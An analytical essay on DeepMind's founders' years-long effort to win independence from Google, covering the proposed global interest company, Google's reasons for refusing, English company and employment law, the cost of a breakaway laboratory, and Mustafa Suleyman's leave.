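All this can also look like a plan to give Demis Hassabis a company of his own. Hodson wrote that Hassabis, like many founders, was reluctant to hand over the business he had nurtured, and had always insisted that it stay in London. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby described the standard criticism that Hassabis is so consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world that he has become "messianic", and that this distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby thought this typical of successful founders. Independence would also have freed DeepMind from Google's managers, and a spin-out with shares could have made its staff rich.

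The claim about money is the weakest part of this objection, at least against the later plan. A guarantee company has no shares, so neither the founders nor their staff could have owned a stake that rose in value with AGI. They could have paid themselves well, but people who mainly wanted equity would have chosen a different structure. Olson's account of the 2014 sale also supports the founders. She told Keen On America that they turned down $800 million from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg refused to accept an ethics board with legal control of AGI, then took $650 million from Google, which agreed to one. They are unlikely to have given up $150 million just to look principled. But Mallaby gives other reasons for choosing Google, including its computing power, so the board probably accounted for only part of what they gave up.

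The charge about control is harder to reject. On a 3-3-3 board, Alphabet's three directors and two independents could have fired Hassabis against DeepMind's wishes, so he was accepting a real limit on his power. But the same board would have made his position more secure, because until then Alphabet could fire him on its own. Every proposed structure moved power away from Google, and much of it went to the founders. The founders were also approaching the independents, who would have known they owed them their seats.

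Freedom from Google's managers also did not mean that DeepMind's researchers could publish freely. Hodson found that some struggled to publish because their work had to pass through layers of internal approval. The company believed it had to be careful not to frighten the public about AGI. An independent DeepMind might have been just as secretive, and its trustees might have seen only what its managers chose to show them.

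The founders' argument that one company shouldn't control AGI could be right even though they would have benefited from independence. Their motives matter more for judging the design, because independents chosen by the founders would have been a weak check on them.

In 2022 Suleyman founded Inflection AI, independently of Google, with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. It was a public benefit corporation, an American form in which directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he presented such companies as a way to "experiment" with incentives and governance. Inflection was much closer to an ordinary company than the planned DeepMind, since a public benefit corporation has shareholders who elect its directors. Inflection raised more than a billion dollars, and investors on that scale usually want shares. DeepMind's founders could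 propose a company without shares because they expected Google to fund it.

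## Google's case for keeping control

No Google executive has publicly explained why the company refused to give DeepMind independence. The reported reasons come mostly from people on DeepMind's side. But Page, Pichai and Porat have all described how Alphabet decides which businesses to run outside Google, and their statements help show whether the reasons Google's executives gave DeepMind's founders reflected views they already held.

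### AI as Google's core business

In Mallaby's account, Pichai argued that Alphabet's other companies were for ventures unrelated to Google's core business. He said DeepMind didn't qualify because AI was becoming central to search and cloud computing, and that Google should not give up its AI scientists.

Page had stated the principle first, in his announcement of Alphabet, reprinted in Page and Pichai's *2015 Founders' Letter*. He wrote that the new group would hold the companies "pretty far afield of our main internet products". His examples were in health, including a contact lens that senses glucose. Liedtke (2015) reports in *Google founder hopes Alphabet spells innovation* that Page told a dinner audience much the same that November.

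In 2015 Page could reasonably have thought DeepMind passed this test, because its best-known program played Atari games, which was far afield. By the time of the 2018 term sheet, it was much harder to argue that DeepMind passed. In his letter for Alphabet's 2017 annual report, Brin listed what AI was already doing for the company, including translating more than 100 languages, captioning over a billion videos and making data centres more efficient.

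Pichai was making this strategic argument by 2016, so he did not invent it in 2021 to justify a refusal. In his part of the 2016 founders' letter, he predicted that "we will move from mobile first to an AI first world". He also said that "we" had been building "the best AI team" for years, and cited AlphaGo's victory as an example of what that team could do. He wrote this as Google's chief executive, months before the first term sheet ran into objections, and was already counting DeepMind's work as Google's.

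The founders answered that Google would keep a licence. That might have been enough for search, where Google would have used DeepMind's methods in its own products. But Google's cloud business sells AI tools to other companies, so Google would have needed the right to resell whatever DeepMind invented. It would also have wanted to stop DeepMind from offering the same inventions to Amazon or Microsoft. An independent DeepMind would have had good reason to refuse that restriction, because it would have needed revenue.

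Pichai also wanted to keep DeepMind's researchers, and a licence would cover only their inventions. In Decoder's *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), he said Google had "arguably, two of the top three, maybe, research teams in the world", meaning DeepMind and Google Brain. Google had deliberately kept them apart because they had different strengths and DeepMind had believed in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward) when Google did not. Later the teams needed to pool their computing power to build larger models. They began working together on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and Pichai then merged them.

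The best argument for Google's position is probably that, as DeepMind's owner, it could leave the laboratory alone for years and still redirect it when language models became the centre of the industry. In 2018 nobody knew which line of research would matter most. If DeepMind had become a global interest company, Google would have had to ask an independent board to move scientists from their own projects to a commercial product, and the board could have refused. Later events support this argument. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched" against OpenAI.

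Refusing to release DeepMind kept the organisation together under Google, but its scientists could still resign, so Google had to persuade them to stay. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and the former head of its AI research, left with several colleagues to start a company, and Google agreed to invest in it, Axios reported.

### Isomorphic Labs and the other Alphabet companies

About six months after Google ended the talks, Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs using DeepMind's protein-structure program, AlphaFold, and later methods. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*, described it as a for-profit venture and the third major Alphabet company in the life sciences, after Verily and Calico. Hassabis led it while remaining chief executive of DeepMind.

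Pichai's rule allowed Alphabet to give Hassabis a separate AI company, Isomorphic, even though it had just told him that his AI laboratory could not be separate. Isomorphic sells to the pharmaceutical industry, which has little to do with search, and Page had used health as his example of a business that belonged outside Google.

The comparison shows that an AI company can operate outside Google, so the rule makes sense only if it concerns what a company sells. Many other Alphabet companies depend on AI, including the driverless-car company Waymo, and The Information called the bets "essentially a wager" on Alphabet's ability to develop and use it. Isomorphic applies AI to one market far from Google's business, while DeepMind was developing general methods that almost any Google product might use.

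However, Isomorphic is weak evidence that this rule was Google's real reason. Alphabet owned the new company and stood to profit from it, and no independent board could keep its technology from Alphabet. A parent company that cared only about ownership would also have approved Isomorphic and refused the global interest company.

Alphabet's own accounts are a better test of Pichai's argument that DeepMind was reportedly too important to be one of the group's "Other Bets", and they count against it. Alphabet reported DeepMind in that category, which covers businesses outside Google, for more than seven years, until January 2023. Engadget (2020) counted it among the group's ten original companies, and in 2019 Business Insider listed Hassabis among the executives who ran the bets. Hassabis himself referred to "other Alphabet companies" in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*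 (2019).

These accounts are hard to reconcile with Mallaby's report that Harrison had to propose making DeepMind a bet in 2015. Alphabet probably gave DeepMind the accounting category without the independence the founders wanted. It could then list DeepMind's losses separately from Google's while Google kept using DeepMind's research and executives negotiated over its future.

Porat came closest to stating a rule in public on Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023), when she said that Alphabet folded a bet into Google "only when that Bet supports" the products of Google or of the wider group. Her example was Chronicle, a cybersecurity company that had joined Google's cloud business. Nest had also returned to Google in 2018. She said DeepMind was now moving to Alphabet's corporate costs because its research was "core to that future" across the group's products.

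Her "only when" means that Alphabet wouldn't absorb an unrelated business, but not that every useful business must join Google. DeepMind had been useful for years, with work on data centres and the battery life of Android phones, and Alphabet had left it among the bets. Pichai's rule was a poor reason to deny DeepMind the status of an Alphabet company, which it already had on paper. It was a much better reason to refuse a full separation, because Alphabet could never have brought DeepMind back as it did Nest and Chronicle.

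### The money and the shareholders

Google also reportedly told DeepMind that a nonprofit-like structure made no sense after what Google had spent on the company. Taken literally, this is a weak argument, because past spending is not in itself a reason to keep something. By 2021 Google had already paid the purchase price and covered years of losses, and keeping control would not change that.

Google had paid for DeepMind when DeepMind had almost nothing to sell, and a company that takes such a risk expects to own the result if the research succeeds. The founders wanted Google to keep funding DeepMind but give up ownership. Under the 2018 term sheet, Google would have spent $15 billion over ten years and received a licence. If it had spent the same amount and kept ownership, it would also have had the patents, the staff and any AGI. Keeping ownership was therefore the better commercial choice,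 unless so many researchers would have left that there was little to own.

Alphabet could afford the proposed $1.5 billion a year, which was about 2.5 per cent of the $59 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2022. The main drawback for Google was that it would give up ownership of whatever DeepMind built next.

The directors' duties to shareholders somewhat strengthen the case for keeping control. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, according to the cover of its *Form 10-K* for 2018, so its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Page and Brin's majority of the votes protected the directors from removal, but other shareholders could still have sued, and the directors would have had trouble defending a decision to give away a valuable laboratory for nothing.

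But courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves, have no personal stake in a decision and can point to a business purpose. Google's directors could have cited the licence and the risk that DeepMind's best people would leave if Google refused. Their duty prevented them from giving up control of DeepMind for nothing, but they still had considerable freedom to negotiate terms.

The duty to shareholders is a serious objection to the global interest company but a much weaker one to the partial spin-out, which Google also turned down. In an ordinary spin-out, Alphabet could have kept shares in DeepMind or distributed them to its own shareholders, who would then have profited if DeepMind did. The global interest company would have been limited by guarantee and had no shares to distribute, so Alphabet's investors would have lost any claim on the profits from AGI beyond what the licence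 gave Google. Google therefore had to rely mainly on Pichai's argument about strategy to refuse the partial spin-out.

None of this answers the founders' main point, which was that no single company should control AGI. Pichai came nearest to a reply when he told Decoder that because Google was a bigger company, "we will come to it in a more responsible way". He had some evidence for this. Google had built LaMDA, a conversational model, before ChatGPT appeared, and in an early demonstration restricted it, on safety grounds, to playing the planet Pluto. A company with billions of users also has a lot to lose from a dangerous product. But the founders worried that using AGI could be good for Google and bad for other people, and in that case the fear of losing business wouldn't restrain Google.

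### Why Page's support was not enough

According to Mallaby, Page at first thought a spin-out would benefit shareholders by making the company simpler and raising its share price. Engadget noted that Google created Alphabet partly because investors wanted a clearer view of its growing collection of businesses. When Page announced Alphabet, he promised to make the company "cleaner and more accountable" and to report Google's results separately from the rest.

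A spin-out could have raised Alphabet's share price by removing DeepMind's losses from its accounts. Investors often value a company at a multiple of its annual profit. If they paid $25 for each dollar of Alphabet's profit, and DeepMind lost $400 million a year, slightly more than it did in 2017, a spin-out would have added about $10 billion to Alphabet's value, ignoring tax. That was a small gain for a company worth several hundred billion dollars, but it meant that Page did not have to choose between his investors and Hassabis.

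The expected rise in the share price depended on somebody else paying DeepMind's bills. Once the plan required Google to provide $1.5 billion a year, a separation would have cost it far more than DeepMind's losses did. The separation might still have made the company simpler, but it could no longer be expected to lift the share price by raising profits. Page may have had other reasons to keep favoring the plan, including his trust in Hassabis, but the deal was now very different from the one he first liked.

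Page had also given away much of his authority over the question. In 2015 he described his model for Alphabet as having a strong chief executive run each business, with himself and Brin "in service to them as needed". The two founders kept the power to allocate capital, so Page could promise DeepMind money. But Pichai was responsible for Google's products, and whether they could do without DeepMind was the kind of decision Page had delegated to him. Once the deal needed Pichai's consent, Page could get his way only by overruling the man he had just put in charge of Google. He would also have needed Brin's votes for a majority, and Brin objected to outside overseers.

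### The years of delay

Google's conduct in the talks is harder to defend than its reasons for keeping control. If AI had been central to the company since 2016, Pichai could have told DeepMind's founders that year and ended the talks. Instead, Google exchanged drafts with them, signed a term sheet in 2018, later withdrew, and did not give a final refusal until April 2021.

Google may have been undecided about DeepMind's independence. DeepMind's commercial value was uncertain in 2016, and executives could have changed their minds as language models improved. Pichai's plan to split DeepMind also looks like a real attempt at compromise. But uncertainty about the technology doesn't explain Pichai's own position, because his public statements about AI hardly changed.

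Divided authority explains more. Harrison and Page were open to a separation, while Porat and Pichai had strong reasons to resist one. A company split in this way could easily sign a term sheet that supporters of the separation wanted, then fail to turn it into a contract that opponents would have to carry out. DeepMind's founders also had reason to keep negotiating, because some of the people they were dealing with meant what they offered. According to Axios, Mallaby writes that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to persuade Google to let DeepMind go, which suggests that at least some people at Google took the offer seriously.

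This explanation doesn't account for the delay after December 2019, when Pichai took charge of Alphabet as well as Google. He no longer needed to persuade Page, yet another sixteen months passed before DeepMind's staff heard that the talks were over. The pandemic may explain part of the delay. The rest fits a less flattering explanation, that Google let the talks continue because a clear refusal might have driven researchers away. Continuing them required very little of Google, and people who expected independence had a reason to stay.

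No reporter has produced a document or a witness showing that Google deliberately gave the founders false hope. But the founders could have had much the same experience if executives dreaded an argument with valuable employees and kept putting it off. Most likely, Google was divided until 2019 and then slow to deliver bad news.

The delay also helped Google's financial argument. Google covered DeepMind's growing losses throughout, and eventually told the founders that it had spent too much to accept a nonprofit-like structure. It had spent a large part of that money while still discussing such a structure with them.

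## Could DeepMind have left without Google's consent?

Google could take its time because it already owned DeepMind. The founders' alternative was to leave, raise money elsewhere and build a new laboratory. According to Mallaby, they wanted to raise $5 billion. Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion, and Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, turned them down. The founders' advisers thought leaving was feasible.

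DeepMind could not leave as a company without its owner's consent, because only the owner could sell it or give it away. But its staff were free to quit, since English courts don't force anyone to keep working for an employer. The plan was therefore a threat to take the staff elsewhere, which could only help in the talks if Google believed that many of them would go and that somebody could pay them.

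### Paying for a new laboratory

Hoffman's pledge covered a fifth of the target. He was an unlikely ally because, according to Mallaby, he and Musk had double-crossed Hassabis over OpenAI in 2015. He also joined the board of Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors, in 2017. Pledges are also not always paid in full. OpenAI announced $1 billion of commitments when it launched, but it disclosed in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors.

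DeepMind's accounts allow a rough estimate of how long $5 billion would have lasted. Suppose the founders received all of it on the first day, earned no interest and ran a laboratory that lost as much as DeepMind did. They would have had £3.85 billion at $1.30 to the pound, which is close to the average rate for 2017 to 2019. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, so its losses grew by an average of 30 per cent a year. If a laboratory loses L in its first year and its losses grow at a yearly rate g, it loses a total of L × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g over n years. Setting that total equal to £3.85 billion and solving for n gives the last column of this table.

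| First-year loss | Years of money if losses stay flat | Years of money if losses grow by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| £282 million (DeepMind's loss in 2017) | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| £477 million (DeepMind's loss in 2019) | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| £742 million (the 2019 loss with no revenue from Alphabet) | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The bottom row is the most realistic for a laboratory of DeepMind's size, because its customers were other Alphabet companies. DeepMind's 2019 revenue was £265.5 million (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*), and a breakaway DeepMind would probably have lost all of it at once. With only Hoffman's $1 billion, it would have run out of money in about a year.

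The growth rate is the weakest assumption. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* puts the 2018 loss at £470 million, so nearly all the growth came in that one year. City AM also gives a higher loss for 2017, £302 million, which would lower the average growth rate to 26 per cent.

Computing would have raised the cost. DeepMind trained its systems on Google's machines, including AI chips that Google designed and other cloud companies did not offer. Google has not published what it charged, but *DeepMind’s mounting losses show why it’s hard to run an AI research* suggests that DeepMind probably paid a discounted price. A new laboratory would have paid the market price, possibly to Google.

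The losses also depended on what Alphabet's companies chose to pay one another. DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The profit came from its owner's decision to pay it more, so it did not show that DeepMind could support itself. Total spending is a better guide to what independence would have cost. Administrative expenses were £717 million in 2019, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, and £1,391 million in 2023, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The founders' $5 billion would have covered more than five years of spending at the 2019 level, but less than three at the 2023 level.

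The founders did not need to rebuild the whole of DeepMind, although all of this assumes that they would have. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reports that DeepMind employed around 1,000 people in 2019 and spent £468 million on staff and related costs. At that average, 200 people would have cost about £94 million a year, leaving most of the $5 billion for computing. A group of that size with that much computing would have been a formidable laboratory in 2018. The advisers' view is much easier to defend if they had such a group in mind.

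The founders might also have earned money from outside customers. Dastin reported that DeepMind worked on applying AI to financial trading and held exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Staff were surprised that Hassabis didn't make the project a priority, and DeepMind eventually dropped it. Any profits would have belonged to Google while it owned DeepMind, but a successful trading business would have helped persuade investors that the team could support itself after leaving Google.

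Debt was a problem only if the founders wanted to take the company itself, because staff who resigned would not have owed any of it. At the end of 2018, DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, City AM reported. If DeepMind had tried to separate without Alphabet's consent, Alphabet could have demanded repayment, and DeepMind could not have paid. Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019, according to Thomson, while the talks were still going on. No source connects the waiver with the talks, and parent companies often write off loans that their subsidiaries cannot repay.

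### What a sole shareholder can do

DeepMind's founders gave up their seats on its legal board before they sought independence, and none of them held one when they told staff at Aviemore in 2017 that DeepMind would become a global interest company. The Companies House register entry, *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, shows that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all resigned as directors on 24 January 2014. Kenneth Yi, an attorney who gave Google's California headquarters as his address, became a director the same day and was still one when the 2024 accounts came out. Other directors have given Google's Dublin offices as their address.

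DeepMind's managers ran the laboratory because the directors let them. The company's accounts for 2024 state that, as is normal for a company of its size, the directors delegate operational decisions to management, which reports on important matters to Alphabet's board. Directors can usually take back authority they have delegated. When Hassabis stepped aside in August 2026, Pichai did not appoint another chief executive. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Pichai put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of daily operations as a senior vice president who reports directly to him.

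If the founders had still been directors, Google could have removed them by its vote alone, whatever the company had promised them by contract. The Companies Act 2006 entitles a director facing removal only to notice, a written statement to the shareholders and a chance to speak at the meeting. Google was the only shareholder, so Hassabis would have been making his case to the company that had called the vote. He could still have claimed compensation for a broken contract.

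The weighted votes that the House of Lords accepted in *Bushell v Faith* would not have protected him from dismissal either, because the founders had sold all their shares. A director can use such votes to block a dismissal only if he holds enough shares, as an article on Mondaq explains.

As sole shareholder, Google also had the votes to change DeepMind's articles, which requires a three-quarters majority under the provisions of the Act headed *Alteration of articles* and *Special resolutions*. The standard articles that many British companies adopt also let shareholders with the same majority order the directors to do something or to stop doing it, according to Company Law Club's *Model articles*.

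Entrenchment, which makes an article of association harder to change, would not have helped DeepMind much. Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association* says that a company can require a third party's consent, so DeepMind's articles could have barred anyone from removing the Ethics Board's control of AGI without that board's agreement. But *Companies Act 2006, Section 22* (2006) lets a company's members change an entrenched article if they all agree, and Google, as DeepMind's only member, could have done so alone. DeepMind could not have prevented this by declaring the article permanent, because the Act does not let a company make an entrenched provision unchangeable, as ACCA's *Companies Act 2006 part 2* explains.

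The Ethics Board would also have struggled to enforce such an article in court. The articles are a contract between a company and its members, and between the members, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006). A non-member has no general right to sue under them.

If the founders had kept a single share in 2014, or given one to a charitable trust, Google would have needed the holder's vote to claim the agreement of all the members. A carefully drafted article of association requiring the holder's consent would then have been very hard to remove. After the sale, DeepMind could issue such a share only if Google allowed it, so the founders had to ask Google for a protection that might have been easy to get in 2014.

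### Whether the Review Agreement gave DeepMind any power

Since Google could rewrite the articles, the founders needed a promise from Google itself. English courts will enforce some such promises. In *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992), the House of Lords held that shareholders can make binding contracts about how they will vote, even though a company cannot give up its statutory power to change its constitution.

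The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which reportedly gave the Ethics Board control of any AGI, may have been legally binding on Google. Hodson's source believed that it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". This is plausible, because Google signed it with legal advice and as part of a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a court would have been reluctant to treat it as merely symbolic.

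However, somebody has to enforce a contract. If DeepMind and Google were the only parties, the decision to sue Google belonged to DeepMind's directors, whom Google had chosen. The two companies could also have agreed to amend or cancel the contract. The founders would have been much safer if they had signed it personally, or if it had given the members of the Ethics Board their own right to sue. Since 1999, English law has allowed contracts to give that right to people who are not parties. Competent barristers would surely have seen the problem, so the agreement may well have dealt with it.

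There is no report that anyone invoked the agreement. The founders had some chances to test how far Google would respect DeepMind's separateness. In November 2018 Google absorbed the health team, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice, Hodson found. In October 2019 DeepMind distributed intellectual property, a transfer that City AM connects with Google's takeover of the health business. But the agreement probably did not apply in these cases, because an app that warns doctors about deteriorating patients is not AGI. The lack of any known attempt to use the agreement in those years is therefore only weak evidence that it was worthless.

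The founders spent six years trying to obtain a board and a new legal structure, which suggests that they did not think the agreement was enough. They may have doubted that they could enforce it. They may also have wanted more than it offered, since it reportedly covered AGI and left Google free to direct everything DeepMind built before then. The agreement may still have helped them by giving Google a reason to negotiate a replacement. But Google ended the talks in 2021 without a new deal, which would be surprising if it wanted to get rid of the agreement.

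Even at its strongest, the agreement gave DeepMind no right to leave. It also made resigning less attractive to the three founders, because they would have left DeepMind's technology with Google and probably lost their seats on the Ethics Board. The remaining members would then have had to restrain Google without the founders, who had most wanted the board to do so.

### What departing staff could take with them

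The founders' contracts, like the Review Agreement, are not public, but senior employees in Britain commonly accept non-compete and non-solicitation clauses. The first stops them from working for or starting a competitor for a fixed period after they leave, and the second stops them from recruiting former colleagues. English courts enforce these clauses only if they protect a legitimate business interest and are no broader than reasonably necessary. A court would probably have refused to keep Hassabis out of AI for five years, but it might well have enforced a ban of six months or a year.

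The founders had also sold a business, and courts enforce non-compete agreements more readily against sellers than against employees, because a buyer who pays for a company's goodwill can reasonably expect the seller not to compete with it. If the founders made such an agreement in 2014, it had probably expired by the time the talks ended, since these restrictions usually last a few years. Google could have renewed it when it changed their payouts, though no source says it did.

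A group departure carried more legal risk than a single resignation. Senior staff owe their employer loyalty while they work there, and organising colleagues to leave for a rival can breach that duty even without a non-solicitation clause. In 2008 the High Court granted the bank UBS an injunction against Vestra, a new wealth manager that dozens of UBS staff had left to join. Google could have sought a similar injunction, and would have wanted to know what Hassabis had said to Hoffman, Tsai and his own researchers while he was its employee.

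Staff who left DeepMind without Google's consent could not have taken its code, data or trained models. In Britain an employer normally owns the software that employees write and the inventions they make in the course of their duties. The staff could still have used their skills and anything in their published papers. That would have helped them a great deal, because AI researchers who have built a system once can build it again much faster. Alphabet might also have sued. Waymo, another Alphabet company, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that a former engineer had taken its trade secrets, and a year later Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million.

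The founders' advisers answered some of this by arguing that leaving would serve the public interest. Under English law, a court can refuse to enforce a restriction on someone's work if it harms the public, and the public interest can sometimes justify revealing confidential information. An advocate could have argued that the world would be safer if the scientists most likely to build AGI answered to more than the shareholders of one company.

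This probably would not have been enough. Judges usually decide these cases by asking whether the restriction is reasonable between employer and employee, and rarely strike one down on public-interest grounds alone. A judge would also have had to accept a contested prediction about a technology that did not exist. The defence for using confidential information mainly protects people who expose wrongdoing, so it would have been a weak defence for using Google's code to compete with Google.

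The argument could have been much more effective outside court. Google would have looked terrible suing celebrated scientists who said they were trying to keep a dangerous technology out of one company's control. Even if Google had won an injunction, its executives might have regretted seeking it.

### Loyalty, payouts and publicity

Hodson thought that staff loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over his sole shareholder. Many employees felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and Google was better off employing them through DeepMind than losing them to Facebook or Apple. This loyalty was the founders' best source of bargaining power because a shareholder vote could not remove it. Google could have dismissed Hassabis quickly, but it might then have spent years trying to replace the employees who followed him.

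But staff who admired Hassabis would not necessarily have resigned for him. They would have given up very high pay, and probably unvested Google shares, to join a laboratory that had no computers and might have faced a lawsuit. The takeover of DeepMind Health angered the health team, and people close to the team told Hodson that more of its members planned to leave, but the takeover went ahead. Ben Laurie, a prominent security engineer who left DeepMind around that time, went back to Google.

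The payouts from the 2014 sale, which Alphabet reportedly delayed for the founders, also discouraged a walkout. Hassabis may not have cared much about the money, but early employees with mortgages and smaller fortunes were more likely to, and a walkout would have needed them too. Once the payments arrived, they could have made leaving easier, because people who have just become rich find it easier to take a risk. If so, the threat of a walkout should have been strongest around early 2021, but it evidently did not dissuade Google from ending the talks shortly afterwards.

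DeepMind was also good at attracting favourable publicity, which was useful to Google when critics were accusing it of invading users' privacy and spreading fake news. Hodson called this a source of leverage that DeepMind had to keep replenishing. Some of this leverage was weaker than it appeared. DeepMind said in 2016 that it had cut Google's energy bill by 40 per cent, but insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated, and that Google had been using algorithms to run its data centres efficiently long before it bought DeepMind. Google's executives could check such claims against their own bills, so they were less likely than newspaper readers to be impressed.

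The founders never used publicity to pressure Google. They kept their negotiations secret for six years, and the public learned of them only after the talks had failed. Secrecy made sense while the founders hoped for an agreement, because Google's executives were unlikely to be generous if they felt ambushed. But it also let Google refuse without explaining itself publicly.

For much of this period, the founders would have given up a lot by walking away. In 2018 Google was offering them $15 billion and their existing technology. The walk-away plan aimed to raise $5 billion, had a known pledge of $1 billion, and would have left the technology behind. The founders had good reason to prefer Google's offer while it lasted. Google could see this too, and the longer the founders stayed after the offer ended, the less reason Google had to expect them to leave.

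### Whether an independent laboratory would have lasted

Olson doubts that any AI laboratory could have stayed independent of the big technology companies. She told Hendrix that these companies exert a "gravitational pull" because AI is so expensive to build that founders end up accepting their money and, with it, their priorities. Asked whether DeepMind and OpenAI could ever have kept their original ethical aims, she said that losing them may have been inevitable in today's world. She does not accuse Hassabis or Altman of bad intentions.

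The founders' advisers claimed only that a group could leave Google and open a laboratory, and later events mostly support them. The *Book review* of Mallaby's history observes that OpenAI and Anthropic show it was possible, but hard, for an independent company to raise enough money. Anthropic is the closer parallel, because former senior staff of OpenAI founded it in 2021 after leaving together. But they worked in California, which enforces almost no non-compete clauses, so they faced less legal risk than a group leaving DeepMind in London would have. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, a small fraction of what DeepMind's founders thought they needed.

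Olson's argument is stronger about what would have happened after DeepMind left. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic later accepted billions from Amazon and Google. DeepMind's founders would have faced the same pressure to raise money, and not having shares to sell would have made it worse. They would probably have had to choose between staying small and giving up the structure they had left Google to create.

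Still, a laboratory gives up less control by taking a large company's money than by belonging to it. Amazon and Google own minority stakes in Anthropic, but neither can dismiss its directors or rewrite its governing documents alone, whereas Google could do both at DeepMind. A breakaway laboratory that eventually needed a technology company's computers could also have bargained with several companies, which DeepMind could not do as a subsidiary. Olson may be right that the cost of AI would have driven the founders back to a large company, but they could have returned on much better terms.

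A walkout would have been hard to fund in 2018, when no independent laboratory working on AGI had raised anything close to $5 billion. Investors became far more willing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Google had ended the talks a year and a half earlier, and Suleyman had already left to start his own company. Hassabis also disliked raising money, which was one of his reasons for selling DeepMind. After a walkout he would have had to raise a lot of it, probably every year or two.

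Jeff Dean left Google with the company as an investor in his new venture, which shows how much easier it is to leave with Google's help. Dean told The New York Times, as quoted by Axios, that the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", a freedom he did not have at Google. DeepMind's founders had wanted that freedom too, but they also wanted to take a whole laboratory with them and keep its most powerful technology out of Google's control.

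## Mustafa Suleyman's leave and exit, and their effect on the talks

Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder and the governance plan's main advocate, went on leave in the summer of 2019 and never came back. DeepMind announced his move to Google that December, and the talks went on without him until April 2021.

Suleyman, who was not a scientist, had dropped out of Oxford, where he studied philosophy and theology, and later worked in conflict resolution. In a January 2022 podcast interview, published as Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, he recalled helping to bring academics and nonprofits together on deforestation, one of nine negotiating tracks at the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks. The result disappointed him, and he concluded that technology would change the world faster than large international agreements could. The global interest company, with its charter and its would-be trustees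 from politics and the United Nations, looks like the idea of someone with that background.

Suleyman led DeepMind's ethics work and its applied division. Turner and Bergen (2019), in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, described him as a key public face of the company, who spoke to officials about the promise of AI and the safeguards it needed. He told Greylock that Google was the applied division's only customer. Running the division therefore gave him staff, regular dealings with Google's managers and results to show them.

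### The shrinking of the applied division

Suleyman's position weakened in 2018, the year of the $15 billion term sheet. A planned move to California was cancelled, and in November he lost the day-to-day running of the health team, which he had built up to 100 people, roughly a tenth of DeepMind's workforce. The team moved to Google under a new leader, Dominic King, a former surgeon. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) called the transfer "a major milestone for DeepMind!" and wrote that one reason for joining Google in 2014 had been the chance to use its experience of building products for billions of people.

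In July 2017 Britain's data regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records for its health app, Streams, and Suleyman apologised. Shead (2019), in *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding*, wrote that the affair had displeased Google's executives in California. The app itself seems to have been useful. Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019) cites a peer-reviewed paper that found Streams cut the average cost of admitting a patient with acute kidney injury by 17 per cent.

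Google also had an ordinary business reason to take the team. It had just hired David Feinberg to run its own health business and had little use for a second one in London. But the transfer divided DeepMind much as Pichai had proposed in January 2017, with a product going to Google and the research staying at DeepMind. The announcement called DeepMind "a research organisation" that would continue with fundamental research.

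In principle this could have helped the founders, because Google could more easily release a laboratory that ran fewer of its products. But it didn't help Suleyman, whose standing came from those products. His attempt to sell DeepMind's energy-saving methods outside Google also failed when talks with National Grid, which runs much of Britain's electricity network, ended without a deal. The climate team left too. By mid-2019 he still led the applied division, but he had lost much of what he had built there.

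### The complaints and the leave

On 21 August 2019, Turner and Bergen reported for Bloomberg that Suleyman had been "placed on leave" after controversy over some of his projects. A DeepMind spokeswoman told them he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years" and did not say why. According to Digital Health, DeepMind described the decision as mutual and said it expected him back by the end of the year. Suleyman said he needed a "break to recharge". He also tweeted that he was looking forward to returning, according to BusinessLIVE's December 2019 article *Deepmind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set for role at Google*.

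None of these statements mentioned complaints from staff. They became public in January 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after employees complained that he bullied them. Google and DeepMind said jointly that they had looked into concerns about his management style "with the assistance of an external lawyer", according to the Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, which relays a CNBC report. As a result, they said, he had taken professional training, which was still going on, and was "not managing large teams".

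The companies refused to disclose the lawyer's conclusions. Mallaby has since reported that the inquiry found misconduct and that Hassabis recused himself. DeepMind's leaders came close to confirming the finding in an email to staff, published by Business Insider in 2021, which said Suleyman's management style "fell short" of the standard they expected.

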